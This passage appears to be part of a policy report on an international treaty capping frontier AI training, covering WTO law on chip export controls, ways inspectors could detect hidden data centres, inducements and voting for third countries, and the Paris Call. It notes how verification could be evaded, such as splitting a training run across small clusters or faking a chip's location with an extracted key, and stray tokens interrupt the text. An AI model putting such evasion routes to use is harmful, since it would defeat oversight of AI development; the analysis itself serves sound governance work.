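Restrictions on trade with non-members could break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which succeeded GATT in 1995. A treaty between the United States and China cannot take away the rights of France or Brazil under those rules. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan's monitoring of chip prices and treated even informal government pressure to restrict exports as a breach. Since 1995 the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has also forbidden governments to seek or maintain voluntary export restraints that protect an industry, and it lists export-price monitoring as an example. These rules would make the core of the 1986 agreement very hard to defend today.

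A training cap on a country's own companies raises no such problem, since it restricts no imports or exports. Refusing to sell chips restricts exports, so the members would need an exception. Article XXI of the GATT lets a country take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain cases. One covers the materials for nuclear weapons, which helps the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not a group of chip suppliers. Another covers trade in arms, and in other goods meant directly or indirectly for "supplying a military establishment". The article also has exceptions for war "or other emergency in international relations" and for duties under the United Nations Charter.

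WTO panels have rejected the long-standing American position that each country decides for itself when its security is at stake. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit because the two countries were in a serious conflict, but held that panels may check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected American rules on labelling goods from Hong Kong, finding that tension over the territory did not amount to an emergency. The table applies these rulings to AI, though no panel has yet ruled on AI chips or models.

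| Measure | How well a security exception would fit |
|---|---|
| Refusing chips to another country's armed forces or their suppliers | Fairly well, as military supply |
| Refusing all advanced chips to a hostile rival | Arguable, as military supply or an emergency |
| Refusing chips to a friendly country because it has not signed | Poorly |
| Blocking AI services from a friendly non-member | Poorly, under similar wording in the WTO's agreement on services |
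| Setting minimum chip prices or dividing up the market | Hardly at all |

The measures most relevant to this question are therefore the hardest to justify. Washington could argue that any frontier model is a weapon, whoever builds it, but France would answer that it is a US ally whose developers sell to banks and hospitals.

A separate exception, Article XX, covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, and it might suit a treaty against dangerous AI better. A country that uses it may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the ban pressed other governments to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States. An AI treaty would be easier to defend under Article XX if it copied the Montreal rule and let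 members sell chips to any country that kept to the cap, whether or not that country had signed.

The members might ignore an adverse ruling. The WTO's appeal court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a country that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. China complained about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. But a third country could retaliate with tariffs or export controls, and the Netherlands and South Korea have exports they could withhold.

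There are two lawful ways for a treaty's members to get approval in advance. The first is a waiver, which WTO members can grant by a three-quarters vote. They did so in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose members try to keep money from rebel armies by refusing to trade rough diamonds with countries outside it. For AI, many of the countries voting would be the ones at risk of losing access to chips. The treaty's members could also ask the UN Security Council for a binding resolution, which Article XXI expressly covers. The United States and China could not pass one alone, because France and Britain also have vetoes.

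## How third countries would be checked, persuaded to join and given a say

All of these rules fail if nobody notices a large data centre in a third country. Members would then learn of a rival model only when it went on sale, months after they could have started to respond.

### What inspectors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the inspectors' job into three parts: making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, following every new chip to a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies make the processors and their memory.

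Hidden chips are the hardest to check for. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house only 15 per cent, but it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a thorough search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is roughly three times as many as a 90-day training run would need to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but scattered chips of different types would be much less useful than one large cluster.

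Satellites can pick out a big site by its cooling equipment. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents (any mix of chips with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s) draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, and very few American buildings of that size have a cooling tower. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a shipping container.

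Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information, in which a computer program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a government hides its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

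Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP and 289 days to perform 10²⁶. They would take three days to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit in the draft treaty against superintelligence. Better methods also make a small site more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in a little over three years a 10,000-chip site could take 90 days to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today.

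A developer could also split a training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips might be used together to train one large model. They recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could start now by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips could answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far each chip is from each server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

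Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people are available now, but the technical ones need much more research before they could withstand a government determined to cheat.

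| Method | What it needs from the host country | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Yes, for large sites |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | Yes, for large sites |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspectors and cameras | Access to the data centre | Yes |
| Chips that report their location | No regular access, if the chips resist tampering | Not yet |
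| Devices attached to chips | Permission to install and protect them | Not yet |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing, but the host may punish them | Yes |

### Inspecting a country that is not one of the two powers

A third country is in one way easier to check than China, because China makes some of its own AI chips. Nearly all the advanced chips in France or the UAE come from abroad, so sales records give a rough count. American companies also own or use many of the data centres there, and the US government can order them to report on those sites.

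Getting permission to look inside data centres is harder. The United States and China would each admit the other's inspectors in return for sending its own. A third country that had not signed would have no duty to admit anyone, and would not get to inspect American or Chinese data centres in exchange. Sellers could make inspection a condition of buying new chips, but that would not cover the chips a country already had.

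A French or Korean developer might also have to show its plans to officials from the countries where its strongest competitors are based. Governments have some reason to worry about spying, since newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. Baker and colleagues propose limiting this risk with devices that confirm a developer's declaration without revealing its code or data, but many of these do not exist yet. Until they do, inspectors from countries without a frontier developer would probably be more welcome.

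The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the country cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had consented to. This could reassure a smaller country that the two powers were not searching its companies whenever they liked.

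Scher also shows why a ban on AI research would be much harder to check than a training cap. About half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and no known technique could find every cluster that small. Inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter worldwide. A country with a few hundred of them would be easier to monitor than the United States, although a small community may be more loyal to its government.

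Scher and Thiergart point out that checking is easier when few countries have large amounts of computing power, because fewer governments then have to cooperate. The most obvious way to persuade a third country to join is to let it have more chips, but that would make checking harder.

### What would make joining worthwhile

Letting third countries use the leaders' best models would be the inducement that gives away the least. It would help their hospitals, companies and universities, but their engineers would not learn how to build such a model. The offer would also have to be hard to withdraw, unlike the access to Anthropic's best models that Washington cut off in June 2026.

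Buyers want to be able to end the arrangement too. At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, someone asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she said the switch should be a condition of sale.

Participants at the summit also asked for chips, proposing that governments, companies and philanthropies set up shared regional pools to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a global fund to help countries develop the skills and institutions they need.

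A regional pool of chips could be large enough to give local engineers useful experience without threatening a cap. At the price used earlier, 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million. In 90 days they could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 per cent of a 10²⁷ cap. Engineers would learn to manage a large training run, perhaps for a model that works well in languages that American and Chinese companies neglect. The site would also be big enough for satellites to see.

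The treaty's members could hand out many more chips if the chips were hard to use for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest building them in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but it could not easily join other groups to train a large model, because training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Such chips might suit a health ministry that wants to run an open-weight model, but a government that wanted its own frontier developer would see them as a way to keep the country a customer.

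Offers of chips and models would probably attract countries whose membership matters little to the treaty's success. Barbados and Kenya would gain a good deal from a regional pool of chips, but neither is close to overtaking the United States in AI. Under the deal reported in 2025, the Emirati company G42 would receive each year ten times as many chips as that pool would contain. A government in that position would want something it could not buy, such as a promise that Washington would not stop the deliveries.

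Certification could offer more to countries with AI companies of their own. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a government's rules for AI developers met an agreed international standard and whether the government enforced them. Members would restrict imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict chip exports to those countries. Companies in a certified country could trade freely with members.

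Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' safety regulators. It downgraded India's in January 2014, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until it restored the rating in April 2015. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, lists countries that fall short. The UAE was on its "grey list" from March 2022 to February 2024 and tightened enforcement to get off it, although it was not itself a member.

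Certification would be compatible with a third country's wish to build its own models if the same cap applied to everyone. Mistral could then train a model as large as OpenAI's and sell it in every member country. If the standard set a lower limit for newcomers, certification would work like the chip quotas of 2025, and countries with strong developers would have little reason to seek it. The members' market also has to be large. Access to the American, Chinese and European markets would be very valuable, but access to only a few small countries would not cover the cost of the inspections.

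No organisation yet certifies countries for AI. The closest recent proposal came from Emmanuel Macron, the French president, who told the Barbados summit that agreeing to the principles of his Paris Call should be a condition for market access. But those principles are too vague for an inspector to check whether a country follows them.

### A council of two or a treaty among many

The two powers could write the limits themselves and admit others later, or negotiate with many countries from the start. The NPT is an example of the first approach. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature less than a year later. Countries without nuclear weapons won stronger wording on access to civilian technology, a promise of disarmament talks and regular review conferences, but not a deadline for disarmament. France and China stayed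 out until 1992.

Broad negotiations usually take much longer. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. An AI treaty on that timetable would not take effect until the 2040s. In that time, a frontier developer might train many generations of models, and third countries would keep buying chips.

A council of two would also cover most of the problem at first, because the United States and China have more than four fifths of the AI computing capacity added since 2022. The few other countries most likely to cause leakage include the UAE, France, Britain and South Korea. Bringing in 180 other countries would do little to reduce leakage, but it would make the rules more legitimate and could make votes in the United Nations easier to win.

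The main danger of starting with two members is that they may never share control. The UN Security Council has added elected seats only once, in the 1960s, and has never added a permanent one. A treaty should therefore state from the beginning how a country earns a seat, though this is difficult to do well. If the test were the number of chips on a country's soil, the UAE might earn a seat with a data centre that American companies use, and other countries would have a reason to build more data centres. A test that counted only chips owned by a country's own companies would favour the United States even more.

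Voting raises a similar problem. Suppose each country had votes in proportion to its share of that added capacity, with 72 for the United States, 10 for China and 18 for all other countries combined. A simple majority would let the United States decide alone. China could block a decision only if the rules required more than 90 of the 100 votes, but then the other countries could also block any decision by voting together. One vote per country would let governments with no AI industry outvote the United States and China, and neither would agree to that.

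The Montreal Protocol is a better model. Its members can tighten existing cuts by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An AI council could require the agreement of both leaders and a majority of the other members. Each side could then block changes it disliked but could not impose its own.

The rule for what happens to the cap when governments can't agree would matter more than which of them have seats. In the earlier example, a country whose training runs grew 2.5-fold a year needed 4.3 years to reach a fixed cap and more than 17 to reach one that doubled every year. Third countries with AI ambitions would therefore want the cap to stay fixed unless members voted to raise it, while the leaders would want it to rise or expire unless members voted to keep it. Washington and Beijing would probably give other governments a say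 on inspections, testing and access to chips long before they let them vote on the cap.

### The Paris Call and the UN framework

In September 2026 leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI passed certain levels of capability. The countries included the UAE, Canada, Germany and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

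The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, and France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it that day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four research and civil-society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. By the Barbados summit two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that Bessent joined the discussions but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

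Five of the eight countries that the previous sections treated as candidates for the frontier appear on one or both of these early lists. Saudi Arabia, South Korea and India appear on neither. So governments that might gain from American and Chinese restraint have been willing to discuss limits on advanced AI, at least while the limits are vague.

The Paris signatories promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test results and a way to share warnings. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase that leaves each company a lot of freedom. Signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*,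 notes that it is still unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The call sets no limit on capability, computing power or release. It gives third countries no chips, no guaranteed access to models and no vote. It could therefore neither create nor close an opening for an outsider, but its evaluation methods could later serve as the standard for certification.

On 23 November Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common ways to test models, basic transparency and help for countries that lack the means to carry it out. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

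The UN has a much stronger claim to speak for third countries than any club. At its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 countries joined a discussion of AI for the first time, according to allAfrica. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. China has meanwhile built its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose founders include Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). A country that joined both the Chinese and the French initiatives would still have no way to influence a limit that Washington and Beijing set between themselves.

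### Objections to the whole arrangement

Critics could fairly say that such a regime would preserve a world in which two countries lead and everyone else asks for permission. They could point to the NPT, whose nuclear powers promised in 1968 to work towards disarmament but still have their weapons. Its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed statement. The leading countries could likewise promise in an AI treaty to share benefits and then fail to do so.

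An equal cap would answer part of this objection, since every country could train a model as large as the leaders' without breaking the rules. Without a treaty, the leaders would probably keep pulling further ahead of most of their competitors. Under the cap, though, the United States would still have most of the chips and could run far more copies of its models than anyone else. It would also keep whatever its companies had learned from training models above the cap before the treaty began. Third countries would therefore have good reason to insist that the agreement expire after a fixed period unless they voted to renew it.

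A second objection is that the world would be safer with a strong developer outside both powers. Guterres himself has called it "extremely dangerous" that the ability to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies. An independent model would let Europe or India keep services running if Washington cut off access, and would give other governments a way to check what the leaders said about risk.

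Those who fear accidents would answer that every extra frontier developer is another chance for something to go wrong. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each country at the frontier has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 10 per cent with two countries and about 23 per cent with five. Careful newcomers would add less risk than careless ones, but it is hard to dispute that each would add some.

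The two concerns conflict less if a country can build a strong model below the cap. Such a model would be enough to keep its hospitals and government offices running during a dispute. It would not protect the country if the United States and China secretly broke the cap together. A government that feared this more than an accident would want to be free to exceed the cap too, and would need its own people among the inspectors in American and Chinese data centres before it gave up that freedom.

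Washington and Beijing might object that a large membership would weaken the limits, because each new government would want an exemption and negotiators would settle on whatever the least willing one accepted. The vague promises in the Paris Call show how this can happen even in a small group of mostly friendly countries.

Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew while its rules became stricter. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and financial help, and any member that voted against a faster cut still had to follow it. But chemical companies had found substitutes for CFCs that they could sell at a profit. Nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model, so governments would have less reason to accept tighter limits whenever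 the council met.
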